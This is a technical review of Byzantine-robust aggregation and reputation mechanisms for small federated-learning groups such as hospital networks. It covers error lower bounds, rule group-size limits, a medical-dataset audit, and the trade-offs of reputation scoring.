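Suppose three hospitals send similar updates and a fourth sends a different one. The fourth may have accurate data from a rare population, or it may have ordinary patients and wrong labels. If both cases would produce the same four updates, a rule based only on updates must treat them the same way, so it will either penalise an honest specialist or trust a faulty member.

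A faulty member can follow the training procedure exactly but start from bad data. If the honest and faulty members then swap roles, the coordinator still receives the same information. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) make this argument in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* and derive from it a minimum error for every training method. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) use a similar argument in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*.

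More rounds don't solve the problem, because a hospital with consistent label errors and one with consistently unusual patients can send the same updates for years. A reputation score built from those updates can't distinguish them either. The coordinator needs other information, such as trusted test data that include the rare population, or a conversation with the hospital.

### The error that no rule can avoid

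A small example shows how large the error must be. Suppose each hospital has a preferred value for one parameter, and its loss rises by half the squared distance from that value. Three hospitals prefer 0 and the fourth prefers 1. If all four are honest, the best shared value is their average, 0.25. If the fourth is faulty, the best value is 0. The safest choice is the midpoint, 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in either case. If the fourth hospital preferred 2 instead, the unavoidable error would double and the extra loss would quadruple.

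The theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues generalises this. It concerns *gradients*: a member's gradient is the vector of slopes of its loss, one per parameter, and each training step moves the model downhill along it. For any training method, there are groups of members for which the expected extra loss is at least a constant times

δζ² / μ

Here δ is the share of members that may be faulty, ζ² is the largest allowed variance of the honest members' gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. This is a worst case, and a real group may do better.

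The theorem assumes one limit on honest disagreement for every possible state of the model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that even simple regression can violate this assumption, because honest gradients may move further and further apart as the model moves away from its best state. They instead let the variance of the honest gradients be as large as

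G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)²

G limits the disagreement that remains when the shared model is at its best, and B limits how quickly disagreement grows elsewhere. They prove that no method can guarantee a limited error unless f/n < 1/(2 + B²), where f is again the number of faulty members out of n. Below that threshold, the guaranteed extra loss can't be smaller than

(1 / 8μ) × f G² / (n − (2 + B²) f)

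If B is zero, the threshold is one half. With one faulty member out of four, B² must be below 2. With six members, B² must be below 4 if one is faulty and below 1 if two are. The error grows quickly near the threshold. For one faulty member in four, the factor that multiplies G²/8μ is 0.5 at B² = 0, 1 at B² = 1 and 10 at B² = 1.9.

The proof shows why an honest majority may not be enough. In an example with four hospitals, one strongly prefers some distant value, another strongly prefers 0, and the other two prefer 0 so weakly that their losses barely change. Either of the hospitals with strong preferences could be faulty, and the other two provide too little evidence to tell which. A similar problem could arise if only two hospitals in a group treat a particular disease and their updates for it conflict.

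In an extreme test, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest members images of a single digit and added between one and nine faulty members. All four rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of the members were faulty, a threshold that four hospitals reach when one of them is faulty.

One way around these limits is to use a model large enough to fit every honest member's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero as training nears the optimum, so a faulty update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can succeed this way if B² < 1/(60cδ), where c depends on the rule. With one faulty member in four, B² must be below 1/(15c), which allows very little disagreement unless c is small. Even a larger model can't fit both hospitals' data perfectly if they give different diagnoses for identical findings.

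### How many members a rule needs

Some rules have a minimum group size even when the honest members' data are alike. Krum scores a member by its distances to its nearest neighbours and needs n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of members and f is the number that may be faulty. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for members that draw from the same data. The score uses n − f − 2 neighbours. Up to f of them may be faulty, so only n − 2f − 2 are certain to be honest, which is zero for a group of four with one faulty member.

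Suppose that, among the four heart-disease hospitals, Long Beach sends +0.21 instead of its honest +0.08. Its update is then only 0.01 from the Swiss hospital's +0.20, and both get a score of 0.0001, while Cleveland and Hungary still score 0.0004. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so it picks one of the two outermost updates. A fifth hospital would add a second neighbour to each score, so a faulty member could no longer get a good score by staying close to a single specialist.

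Bulyan, a stricter rule built on Krum, needs n ≥ 4f + 3. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), it uses Krum to select n − 2f − 2 updates, then averages the n − 4f − 2 of them closest to their median. With six members, one of them faulty, no updates would be left to average.

| Rule | Condition | 4 members, 1 faulty | 6 members, 1 faulty | 6 members, 2 faulty |
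| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | n ≥ 2f + 1 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Trimmed mean | n ≥ 2f + 1 | Same as median | Valid | Same as median |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | n ≥ 2f + 3 | Needs 5 | Valid | Needs 7 |
| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | Needs 7 | Needs 7 | Needs 11 |

No method in the table is valid when two of four members are faulty. Bulyan needs at least seven members even when only one is faulty, so it cannot be used on any *FLamby* dataset.

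Newer methods can have less obvious conditions. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025), tested with 10 to 100 members, multiplies a score for closeness by a score for variation, to penalise colluders that send nearly identical updates. It measures the variation among a member and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, where f is the assumed number of faulty members. If f is 1, this set contains only the member itself, so the variation is zero and the published formula gives every member a trust score of zero. A group of four can't assume two faulty members, so it would have to change the formula.

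### An audit with four and six sites

Researchers usually test these rules on 20 to 100 simulated members. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, instead used three medical datasets from *FLamby* with their real divisions:

- **Heart disease:** four hospitals with 30 to 199 training records each, and a logistic regression model.
- **Breast cancer survival:** six regions, the largest with 28.6% of the training records, and a linear survival model.
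- **Skin lesions:** six centres, the largest with 53.4% of the training images and the smallest with 1.9%, and a linear classifier on fixed image features.

The audit covered eight rules: plain averaging, the five in the table (counting Krum and Multi-Krum separately), the geometric median and centred clipping. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. *Centred clipping* starts from a reference point, pulls in any update beyond a set radius, and then averages. Malkani ran each rule with equal weights and with weights based on record counts, although the weights make no difference to Krum.

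Every site took a turn as the attacker, and so did every pair of sites where the group size allowed it. The attackers flipped labels, reversed their updates, sent noise or used one of two subtler attacks. Most settings had 20 repetitions, for a total of 54,214 training runs. Malkani matched the attacked runs with runs that left out the attacking site and gave the remaining sites the same random draws. This separates the attack's harm from the loss of the site's honest contribution.

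**One site can determine a weighted median.** The coordinator finds a weighted median by sorting the values and adding up their weights until it reaches half the total. In the skin-lesion group, the site with 53.4% of the images has more than half the weight, so the median always falls on its value and the other five sites have almost no influence. Even when every site was honest, the second-largest centre's accuracy on its own patients dropped to 43.1%, from 74.3% under weighted averaging. When the dominant site attacked, accuracy across the group fell to between 11.7% and 12.6% under most attacks, close to random guessing. The weighted geometric median failed in much the same way.

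Removing one member can also make another a dictator. No hospital holds a majority of the heart-disease records, but Cleveland's share rises to 63.4% if Hungary leaves, and Hungary's rises to 59.9% if Cleveland leaves. A coordinator that excludes a suspect should therefore recalculate the shares before the next round.

The audit also measured each site's influence on the result relative to an equal share. In runs on the heart data with no attacker, the Swiss hospital, which had 30 training records, had 0.49 of an equal share under the median and the trimmed mean, 0.64 under centred clipping and 0.66 under the geometric median. This lower influence didn't necessarily harm patients. Average accuracy was 72.8% under the equal-weight median and 70.9% under equal-weight averaging, and the worst-served hospital also did better under the median. When the median was weighted, the Swiss hospital's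 influence fell to zero.

On the other two datasets, the same rules mostly gave less weight to the larger sites, because their updates were further from the rest. The equal-weight median gave the largest skin-lesion centre 0.48 of an equal share, so the centre with over half the images provided about 8% of the result. The smallest centre got at least 1.56 times an equal share. Krum selected the update from Canada, the smallest breast-cancer region at 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it selected every region equally. The model's score for ranking patients by survival dropped from 82.0 under averaging to 69.0.

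Differences in patients and in the length of training steps can therefore outweigh the greater effect of chance on small members. A coordinator that corrected distances only for record counts would have made the comparison worse on two of the three datasets.

### What an attack costs and what an absence costs

With one attacker, the robust rules worked reasonably well on the six-site datasets. Averaged over all attackers and attacks, equal-weight averaging lost 8.8 points on breast cancer, while the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On skin lesions, equal-weight averaging lost 9.4 points and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. The robust rules made almost no difference on the heart data, where equal-weight averaging ended at 64.3% accuracy under attack and the equal-weight robust rules ended between 64.1% and 65.0%.

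The matched runs help explain such results. The table shows the change in points when the largest site attacks. "Absence" is the effect of leaving the site out, and "attack" is the further effect of its bad updates.

| Rule | Cleveland, heart: absence | Attack | Northeast, breast cancer: absence | Attack | Largest centre, skin: absence | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, equal weights | −8.2 | −7.2 | −3.8 | −18.8 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
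| Average, by records | −1.9 | −15.7 | −3.5 | −25.8 | −15.9 | −17.6 |
| Median, equal weights | −19.1 | +0.3 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Median, by records | −4.5 | −4.3 | −4.7 | −7.9 | −11.4 | −25.1 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | −19.0 | −1.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Centred clipping, by records | −3.1 | −11.1 | −3.5 | −14.1 | −15.6 | −16.1 |

When Cleveland attacks under the equal-weight median, accuracy falls by nearly 19 points, but almost none of that fall comes from the bad updates. Malkani concludes that stress tests without matched runs could lead a group to abandon a defence that works.

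Malkani attributes the losses in the absence column to the unavoidable loss of honest data. That seems right for the skin-lesion centre, since even weighted averaging loses 15.9 points without it. It is less convincing for Cleveland, because weighted averaging loses only 1.9 points without that hospital, so the remaining three have enough data for a decent model. Most of the median's 19-point loss must come from how it combines three very different hospitals.

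This also affects the choice of weights. Malkani recommends leaving record counts out of the robust step, because weighting by them lets a large attacker do more damage. This is clearly right when one site has a majority. But when Cleveland attacked, the weighted median lost 8.8 points in total and the equal-weight median lost 18.8. A group of four without a majority member might prefer the weighted version, if it can accept that its smallest hospital may have no influence.

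The absence column also estimates how much the rest of the group would lose if an honest member were wrongly excluded. Removing an honest Cleveland would lose them between 1.9 and 19.1 points, depending on the rule. The coordinator could limit the loss by changing the rule after the removal.

The excluded hospital can lose much more. Malkani tested each model from the leave-out runs on the patients of the hospital left out. Accuracy was up to 34.4 points lower on the heart data, for Hungary, and up to 42.0 points lower on skin lesions than with a model trained with that hospital's participation. These figures may overstate the harm, because a hospital outside the group could train its own model. Under the weighted medians in the skin-lesion group, the five smaller centres lost at most 0.7 points by leaving, because they had no influence while they were members.

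Malkani found that centred clipping with equal weights was the best overall compromise. Without an attack, it stayed within 0.2 points of equal-weight averaging on two datasets and was 2.5 points better on the heart data. It limits an unusual update without discarding it. For example, if the reference is +0.11, the radius is 0.10 and Long Beach sends −2.00, the coordinator clips that update to +0.01 and leaves the Swiss +0.20 unchanged. The average is then +0.1075, fairly close to the +0.125 that four honest updates would give.

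However, the radius must exceed the normal spread of honest updates, and in the audit it was set from updates known to be honest. A new group could set it this way only if every member behaved well at the start. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) also shows that extreme updates still bias centred clipping, and more so when members' data differ or many members are faulty. Its alternative ignores every update beyond the radius, which removes the bias in the paper's examples. However, a specialist whose updates fell outside the radius would lose all its influence.

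An attack that stays within the normal range can reverse the ranking of the rules. In one of the audit's attacks on the heart data, the attacker sent values one standard deviation from the honest mean. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the equal-weight median but only 0.3 under equal-weight averaging. Even a group that uses a robust rule should therefore check each hospital's accuracy separately.

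All the audit's models were simple, and larger networks may behave differently. The survival results are fragile because the test data contain only 32 deaths, including four in the South and one in Canada. Malkani assumed that sites report their record counts honestly, which favours the weighted rules. The audit measured influence and accuracy but didn't flag any members. A flag based on distance would use the same measurements that reduced the Swiss hospital's influence by up to half.

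### Making members easier to compare

In *bucketing*, the coordinator reduces the differences between members' updates by shuffling them and averaging them in buckets of s, then applies a robust rule to the averages. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this divides the variance by s but can multiply the share of contaminated inputs by up to s. They recommend buckets of two. With 20 honest members and very unequal data, the median reached 80.4% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 98.8% for averaging. Bucketing in pairs raised the median's accuracy to 95.6%.

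Bucketing fails completely with four members. Two pairs give two bucket averages, and the median of two numbers is their average, so the result is the plain average of all four updates. If Long Beach sends −2.00, the result is −0.395. With six members and one faulty, two of the three buckets are clean and the median works. If two of the six are faulty, there is a 4 in 5 chance that they land in different buckets, which makes two of the three buckets bad. A suspicious bucket also makes both of its hospitals suspects, so bucketing is of little use for scoring individual members in a single round.

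In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) avoid the random grouping by using *nearest-neighbour mixing*. They replace each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then apply a robust rule. For the four hospitals with f = 1, each mixed update is the average of three updates.

| Hospital | All honest | After mixing | Long Beach faulty | After mixing |
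| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleveland | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Hungary | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Switzerland | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Long Beach | +0.08 | +0.10 | −2.00 | −0.59 |
| Median | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.14 |

When Long Beach is faulty, mixing moves the median to +0.14, the exact average of the three honest hospitals, and the Swiss update counts in full. When all four hospitals are honest, mixing makes the result worse. It moves the median from +0.11 to +0.10, further from the true average of +0.125, because the other three hospitals all leave the Swiss update out of their averages. Mixing removes whichever member is furthest away, so it helps a specialist only if another member is further out.

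The theory promises nothing for groups this small. Allouah and colleagues describe a rule by a number κ: the squared error of its result is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. After mixing, their guarantee is

κ′ ≤ (8f / (n − f)) × (κ + 1)

With one faulty member, this limit is 2.67(κ + 1) for a group of four and 1.6(κ + 1) for a group of six, both larger than the original κ. Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee improves only if the faulty share is below κ/(8 + 9κ). This threshold is always less than one ninth, so a group with one faulty member would need at least ten members for the guarantee to improve.

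Mixing may still help when the guarantee doesn't improve. Allouah and colleagues tested 17 members, four of them faulty, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Under the worst of five attacks, the median alone reached 19.5% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 42.8% with bucketing and 75.2% with mixing. Mixing is therefore the better choice for a group of that size. Malkani's audit didn't include mixing, so its value for four to six hospitals is still uncertain.

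Another approach is to remove a known cause of the differences before comparing anyone. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, do this for unequal rates of diagnosis. A member's gradient is roughly

p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …

where p₁ is the share of its records in class 1 and g₁ is the average gradient for that class. If the class gradients are similar everywhere, members differ mainly in their shares. The coordinator announces a common target mix, and each member weights its records as if it had that mix. In effect, a record in class 1 gets the weight q₁/p₁, where q₁ is the target share.

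If the patients are reweighted to a target that is half healthy and half ill, each of the 8 healthy patients among the Swiss hospital's 123 gets a weight of 7.7, and each ill patient 0.53. The Swiss update should then look more like Cleveland's, but eight patients account for half of the total weight. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the 123 patients are equivalent to about 30 equally weighted ones, and the update's random error roughly doubles. The hospital would look less abnormal on average, but its updates would vary more from round to round.

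This method doesn't require a minimum number of members, so it suits small groups better than bucketing or mixing. However, Krum still needs a fifth member, and the method relies on each hospital to apply the weights honestly. It also assumes that patients with the same diagnosis are alike everywhere. The Swiss specialist's ill patients probably differ from Cleveland's, and reweighting diagnoses won't remove that difference.

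## Turning round-by-round scores into a reputation

One round's score is weak evidence about a member, especially a small one. Suppose a normal hospital's round scores average 0.74, those of a hospital with many wrong labels average 0.64, and both vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.10. A coordinator that flags every score below 0.69 will flag the normal hospital in 31% of rounds and miss the faulty one just as often. If it first averages each hospital's scores over 25 rounds, the standard deviation of the average is 0.02 and both error rates fall to 0.6%.

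Averaging scores over many rounds therefore reduces the effect of chance and exposes small, persistent departures. But it also makes the coordinator more likely to flag an honest specialist whose scores also average 0.64, from 69% of the time on single rounds to 99.4% on averages of 25 rounds. Averaging removes only errors that vary from round to round, so any consistent bias in the signals used for the round score remains in the reputation.

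### The exponential average

Many mechanisms update a member's reputation T after each round with the formula

T(new) = ρ × T(old) + (1 − ρ) × Q

where Q is the round score and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. At ρ = 0.7, the latest round provides 30% of the reputation, the one before it 21%, and so on. The table follows a member whose reputation and normal round scores are both 0.74.

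| | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation after one, two and three zeros in a row | 0.518, 0.363, 0.254 | 0.666, 0.599, 0.539 | 0.703, 0.668, 0.634 |
| Zeros in a row before it falls below 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Normal rounds needed to return within 0.01 after a single false zero | 9 | 19 | 26 |
| Chance variation that remains, if rounds are independent | 42% | 23% | 16% |

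A single false zero lowers an honest member's reputation by the same total, summed over rounds, at any ρ. At ρ = 0.7, the reputation is 0.222 too low in the first round, 0.155 in the second and 0.109 in the third, and the shortfalls over all rounds add up to 0.74. At ρ = 0.9, the shortfall starts at 0.074 and lasts longer, but the total is also 0.74. If influence is proportional to reputation, the member loses the same total influence in both cases.

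A threshold makes the deep, short dip more dangerous. Suppose the coordinator excludes members below 0.4 and an honest member gets a false zero in 5% of rounds, independently. At ρ = 0.7, two false zeros in a row are enough to exclude the member, and the chance of this within 100 rounds is about 21%. At ρ = 0.9, it would take about six false zeros close together, which practically never happens. However, a hospital whose software really breaks then keeps some influence for six rounds instead of two.

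A longer memory doesn't help the member that always looks unusual. If it scores 0.3 every round, its reputation sinks towards 0.3 at any ρ. Starting from 0.74, it falls below 0.4 after 5 rounds at ρ = 0.7 and after 15 at ρ = 0.9.

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) applies the formula to each member's distance from the geometric median. The round score is 1 for distances up to 3, falls linearly to 0 at 7, and stays at 0 beyond that, so a distance of 4 scores 0.75. The coordinator then weights each member's model by its reputation multiplied by its current round score.

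In a test on network traffic records with ten members, seven of them malicious, the full method classified 98.7% of the records correctly. Accuracy dropped to 84.8% without the reputation. With the reputation alone it dropped to 78.5%, because a reputation responds only after a bad update has done its damage. Multiplying the reputation by the current round's score avoids this delay. A member with a reputation of 0.95 that sends an update scoring 0.1 gets a weight of only 0.095. But an honest member whose update is wrongly scored zero loses all its influence for that round, however good its record.

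The comparison supports using both parts, but the figures may not apply to other groups. A malicious majority can normally move the geometric median anywhere, so the result must depend on how these attackers behaved. The statistics are also unreliable, because Sheikhi and colleagues describe all their comparisons with other methods as statistically significant when six of the nine p-values in their table are above the usual limit of 0.05.

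### Counting good and bad rounds

The *beta reputation* counts rounds instead of averaging scores. After r good rounds and s bad ones, it is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This estimates the probability that the member's next round will be good, starting from no opinion either way. A newcomer has a score of 0.5. A member with eight good rounds and two bad ones has 9/12 = 0.75.

Unlike an exponential average, the counts also show how much evidence the coordinator has. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a system for federated learning without a central coordinator, uses them to calculate an uncertainty, which here is 1/(r + s + 2). A newcomer and a member with 40 good and 40 bad rounds both have a reputation of 0.5, but the newcomer's uncertainty is 0.5 and the other member's is 0.012.

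Counting good and bad rounds requires a cut-off, which can heavily penalise an honest member that scores just below it. If the cut-off is 0.50 and a specialist scores 0.49 in each of ten rounds, its beta reputation is 1/12 = 0.08, while its exponential average would be close to 0.49. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) combines the accept-or-reject decision with a graded score based on how the member compares with the median, so a narrowly rejected member keeps part of its credit.

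A more serious problem is that a long good record can mask later misconduct. After 80 good rounds, five bad ones lower a member's reputation only from 0.99 to 81/87 = 0.93, and it would take 81 bad rounds in a row to bring it below 0.5. A dishonest member can exploit this by behaving well until its reputation is high. The same problem delays the response when an honest hospital's new record system starts to corrupt its data after 80 good rounds.

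### Keeping an old record from hiding new misconduct

One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* uses an ageing factor of 0.95. In the beta formula, this means multiplying r and s by 0.95 before adding each new round, so a record of any length counts for at most 20 rounds. After 80 good rounds and five bad ones, the reputation is 0.75, compared with 0.93 without ageing. If 14 bad rounds follow the 80 good ones, it falls below 0.5.

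Forgetting also increases the damage from false alarms. After 80 good rounds, one round wrongly scored as bad lowers the reputation by 0.046, compared with 0.012 when the coordinator remembers everything. A member with years of good rounds is little better protected from a false alarm than one that joined 20 rounds ago.

Another remedy is to take reputation away faster than members can earn it. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.05 to a member's reputation after a benign round and subtracts 0.15 after a suspicious one, keeping the score between 0 and 1. A member that attacks once must behave well for three rounds to regain what it lost.

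With fixed steps like these, a member that the coordinator flags in 25% of rounds gains as much reputation as it loses. At 20%, its reputation rises by an average of 0.01 per round and ends up near 1. At 30%, it falls by an average of 0.01 per round and ends up near 0. Two honest hospitals with slightly different patients could therefore end up at opposite extremes, although scoring them by the share of rounds in which they weren't flagged would put them at 0.8 and 0.7. Before choosing the steps, a coordinator should find out how often it flags its most unusual honest member.

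A *cumulative-sum test*, which statisticians developed for quality control in factories, adds up small shortfalls until they become conspicuous:

S(new) = S(old) + (target − Q) − k, or 0 if that is negative

The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, and the coordinator raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With a target of 0.74, k = 0.05 and h = 0.8, if a member's round scores drop to 0.59 and stay there, S grows by 0.10 per round and the alarm comes in the ninth round. The member's exponential average would settle at 0.59 and never fall below a threshold of 0.5.

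This sensitivity has a cost for honest members too:

- One false zero adds 0.69 to S, and it takes 14 normal rounds to bring S back to zero. A second false zero with fewer than 12 normal rounds in between raises the alarm.
- A specialist that always scores 0.64 adds 0.05 per round and raises the alarm in round 17.
- If an honest member's scores vary by more than the allowance, chance alone will eventually raise the alarm in a long enough run.

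The coordinator can protect the specialist by using the specialist's own past average as the target. S then stays near zero while the specialist scores 0.64, and grows only if its scores get worse. However, like any comparison with a member's own past, this test misses constant faults and may flag honest changes. The coordinator could use both targets, treating an alarm from the group target as a reason to ask questions and an alarm from the member's own target as a sign that something has changed.

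### New, absent and returning members

Published mechanisms give new members a starting reputation anywhere from 0 to 1. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) starts everyone at 1. When a round makes the shared model noticeably worse, the coordinator multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part by a penalty factor, then restores it gradually after successful rounds. Honest members that trained alongside an attacker lose reputation for a while. The method can distinguish them from the attacker only because different members train in different rounds. In a hospital network where every member trains in every round, all reputations would rise and fall together.

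At the other extreme, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021) starts newcomers at zero. This discourages *whitewashing*, in which a member with a bad reputation leaves and returns under a new identity, but it also means honest newcomers build their reputation slowly. With an exponential average and normal scores, an honest newcomer needs seven rounds to reach half of its eventual reputation at ρ = 0.9, and 14 at ρ = 0.95.

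A starting value in the middle of the scale gives members with low reputations some incentive to re-register. With the steps in *FLARE*, a member at 0 needs ten good rounds to climb back to 0.5, but would start at 0.5 under a new identity. Younesi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that members can't forge identities. This assumption is reasonable among organisations under contract if the coordinator attaches each reputation to the legal entity and not to a user account. It also makes a generous starting value less risky. The contract should also settle what happens to two reputations when hospitals merge.

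The coordinator could also base each member's starting reputation on the first round. Zatsarenko, Chuprov and colleagues tried this in *Trust-Based Anomaly Detection in Federated Edge Learning* (2024), using transactions from the payment network SWIFT divided among ten simulated banks, two of which had false labels. Each bank's starting reputation was 1 minus its model's distance from the centre of the main cluster of models, and the trust score amplified the differences between banks.

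| Bank | Labels | Reputation after round one | Trust after round one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit 1 | Correct | 0.674 | 0.494 |
| Unit 4 | Correct | 0.555 | 0.156 |
| Unit 10 | Correct | 0.536 | 0.109 |
| Unit 3 | False | 0.133 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | False | 0 | 0 |

The other five banks had trust scores of at least 0.576. A trust threshold of 0.2 would have flagged both faulty banks, but also two honest ones. A reputation threshold of 0.3 would have correctly separated the faulty banks from the honest ones, so Zatsarenko and colleagues recommend using reputation at this stage. But the distances are scaled from exactly 0 for the nearest bank to exactly 1 for the furthest, so one bank would start with a reputation of zero even if all ten were honest.

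In a second experiment, six members learned to recognise traffic signs. When one member was faulty, its reputation was high after the first round and reached zero only after the third, so its updates affected the model until then. Some honest members had reputations as low as those of faulty members, which Zatsarenko and colleagues attribute to unbalanced data. The coordinator dropped the two members with the lowest reputations in every round, so when only one was faulty, it always dropped at least one honest member.

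The coordinator also needs a rule for absent members. If it keeps ageing the counts while a member is away, the member's beta reputation drifts back towards 0.5. After 60 missed rounds, a reputation of 0.95 falls to 0.66, and one of 0.07 rises to 0.39. The drift reflects how little the coordinator now knows about the member, but it also lets a bad member improve its standing by waiting. The coordinator could instead freeze the reputation and record the growing uncertainty separately. This suits organisations, which usually have an explanation for an absence, such as a system upgrade.

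### A reputation that decides who gets the model

Xu and Lyu (2021), in *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, use reputation for two purposes, removing bad members and rewarding good ones. Each round has five steps:

1. The coordinator rescales every update to the same length and combines them, weighted by reputation.
2. It calculates each member's round score, the cosine similarity between its update and the combined one.
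3. It updates each reputation with an exponential average at ρ = 0.95, and scales the reputations so that they add up to 1.
4. It permanently removes any member whose reputation is below 1/(3N), a third of an equal share among N members. For four hospitals, the limit is 0.083.
5. It sends back more of the combined update to members with higher reputations. A member with half the highest reputation receives only the half of the parameters that changed most.

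Xu and Lyu tested the mechanism on handwritten digits with ten honest members and two bad ones. Within five rounds, it removed free-riders that sent random updates. It also removed members that multiplied their updates by −100, and honest members then reached 92% to 94% accuracy, compared with 10% under plain averaging. But plain averaging did better when the bad members were free-riders, reaching 97% accuracy compared with 91% to 94% for the mechanism, because random updates largely cancel out.

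Removal within five rounds is surprisingly fast for ρ = 0.95, since an ordinary exponential average would need 22 zeros to fall to a third of its value. It happens because of the rescaling in step 3. When ten honest members earn high round scores, the total grows and a free-rider's share of it shrinks quickly. If the honest updates all point the same way and the free-riders' updates are at right angles to them, the formulas imply that two free-riders in a group of twelve would last three or four rounds. With the same setting, a single free-rider in a group of four would last about twelve rounds, partly because the coordinator compares its update with a combined update of which it makes up a quarter.

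Label-flipping was harder to detect, and the mechanism did not reliably identify attackers who labelled images of 1 as 7 and left the other nine digits alone. In further tests with five honest members and two, five or ten label-flippers, the honest members' reputations fell below the limit, and in almost every case only attackers remained.

The usual measures of success did not reveal this failure. After the mechanism removed them, the honest members kept training alone, so the attackers could no longer affect them and their accuracy on the targeted digit stayed high. In a run with ten honest members and eleven label-flippers, accuracy reached 93.5% and the attack never succeeded. Those two figures alone would suggest that the defence worked, but Xu and Lyu acknowledge that with so many attackers the mechanism can mistake honest members for adversaries and remove them.

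The reward step raises another concern for specialists. In one test without attackers, ten members held between one and ten different digits each. Their final accuracy correlated at 0.998 with the accuracy they could reach by training alone, which Xu and Lyu count as fair because better contributors got better models. But a member with a single digit does badly on a test of all ten, however good its images are. Members averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 53% under plain averaging. Among hospitals, however, giving a worse diagnostic model to the member with unusual patients means worse care for those patients.

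### FLARE

*FLARE* combines several of these ideas. Each member starts at 0.5, and the coordinator calculates three scores for everyone who takes part in a round:

- **Consistency** is an exponential average, with ρ = 0.7, of the cosine between the member's update and the average of its own past updates.
- **Anomaly** is 1 if the update's standardised distance d from the mean update is at most 2.5. Beyond that, it is e^(−0.5(d − 2.5)), so a distance of 4.5 scores 0.37.
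- **Temporal behaviour** is 0.7 times the member's recent participation rate, plus 0.3 / (1 + the variance of its response times).

The reputation is a weighted average of the three scores. A score gets more weight in rounds where it varies widely between members and separates previously suspected members from the rest. This can reinforce a mistake, because if the coordinator wrongly suspected a specialist last month, the score that makes the specialist look worst gains weight this month. Punctuality can also hide bad updates, because if the weights are about equal, a member that always answers promptly earns about 0.33 for that alone.

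The threshold adapts to the state of training:

threshold = 0.5 + 0.4 × convergence − 0.5 × share of suspicious members

The threshold rises as the model converges, because honest updates should then be more consistent. It falls when many members look suspicious, so that the coordinator doesn't exclude too many at once. Members above the threshold keep their full weight. Those between half the threshold and the threshold keep a reduced weight, which Younesi and colleagues call *soft exclusion*, and those below half the threshold have no influence.

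A specialist whose reputation is always 0.4 can be excluded even though its behaviour hasn't changed. When training starts, the threshold is 0.5 and the specialist has a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the convergence measure later approaches 1 and no other member looks suspicious, the threshold approaches 0.9. The specialist's reputation is then below half the threshold, which is about 0.45, so the coordinator excludes it.

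The published pseudocode also makes the fast-loss, slow-recovery rule less useful than it appears. The coordinator raises or lowers each member's score by a step at the end of each round, but at the start of the next assessment it replaces the score of every member taking part with a new weighted average. The steps therefore accumulate only for absent members, whose scores would rise to 1 if they were in good standing and fall to 0 if they were not. In a group of organisations that take part every round, the steps would hardly matter. The program that ran the experiments may work differently. It must at least rescale the distance d, because the printed formula would give a typical honest member a distance of about 650 in the digit model, which has 431,000 parameters.

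Younesi and colleagues tested *FLARE* with 100 simulated members, ten of which trained in each round, and data split unevenly among them (Dirichlet parameter 0.3). On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.2% when 5% of members sent random noise and 85.1% when 30% did. Removing soft exclusion lowered accuracy more than removing any other component, to 83.5% and 76.7% respectively. Removing the decay and recovery of reputation lowered it to 87.9% and 80.0%.

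History seems to help most against attackers who make small, persistent changes to their updates. With 20% of members malicious, removing reputation decay lowered performance on handwritten digits by 4.4 to 5.4 points when the attackers behaved the same way in every round. The drop was 7.8 points when they alternated between good and bad behaviour, and 12.5 when they imitated honest updates but added a small persistent drift. This pattern would be expected if history exposes small departures that add up. The pattern was weaker on the other two datasets, and on CIFAR-10 removing the decay lowered performance by only 1.9 points under the drift attack.

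When attackers kept their updates within the normal spread of honest ones, *FLARE* failed on harder images. Its accuracy was 86.3% on handwritten digits but 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on photographs of house numbers. The full method still did better than any version with a component removed.

It is unclear how well *FLARE* identifies bad members, because the reported scores probably measure how well the model classified images. Younesi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.77 to 0.94 against the four simpler attacks. But the same table gives a score of 0.96 for digits with no attack, where a detection score would have to be zero or undefined because there are no malicious members to catch. For the attack that stays within the normal spread, the F1 scores on all three datasets are also identical to the model's accuracy.

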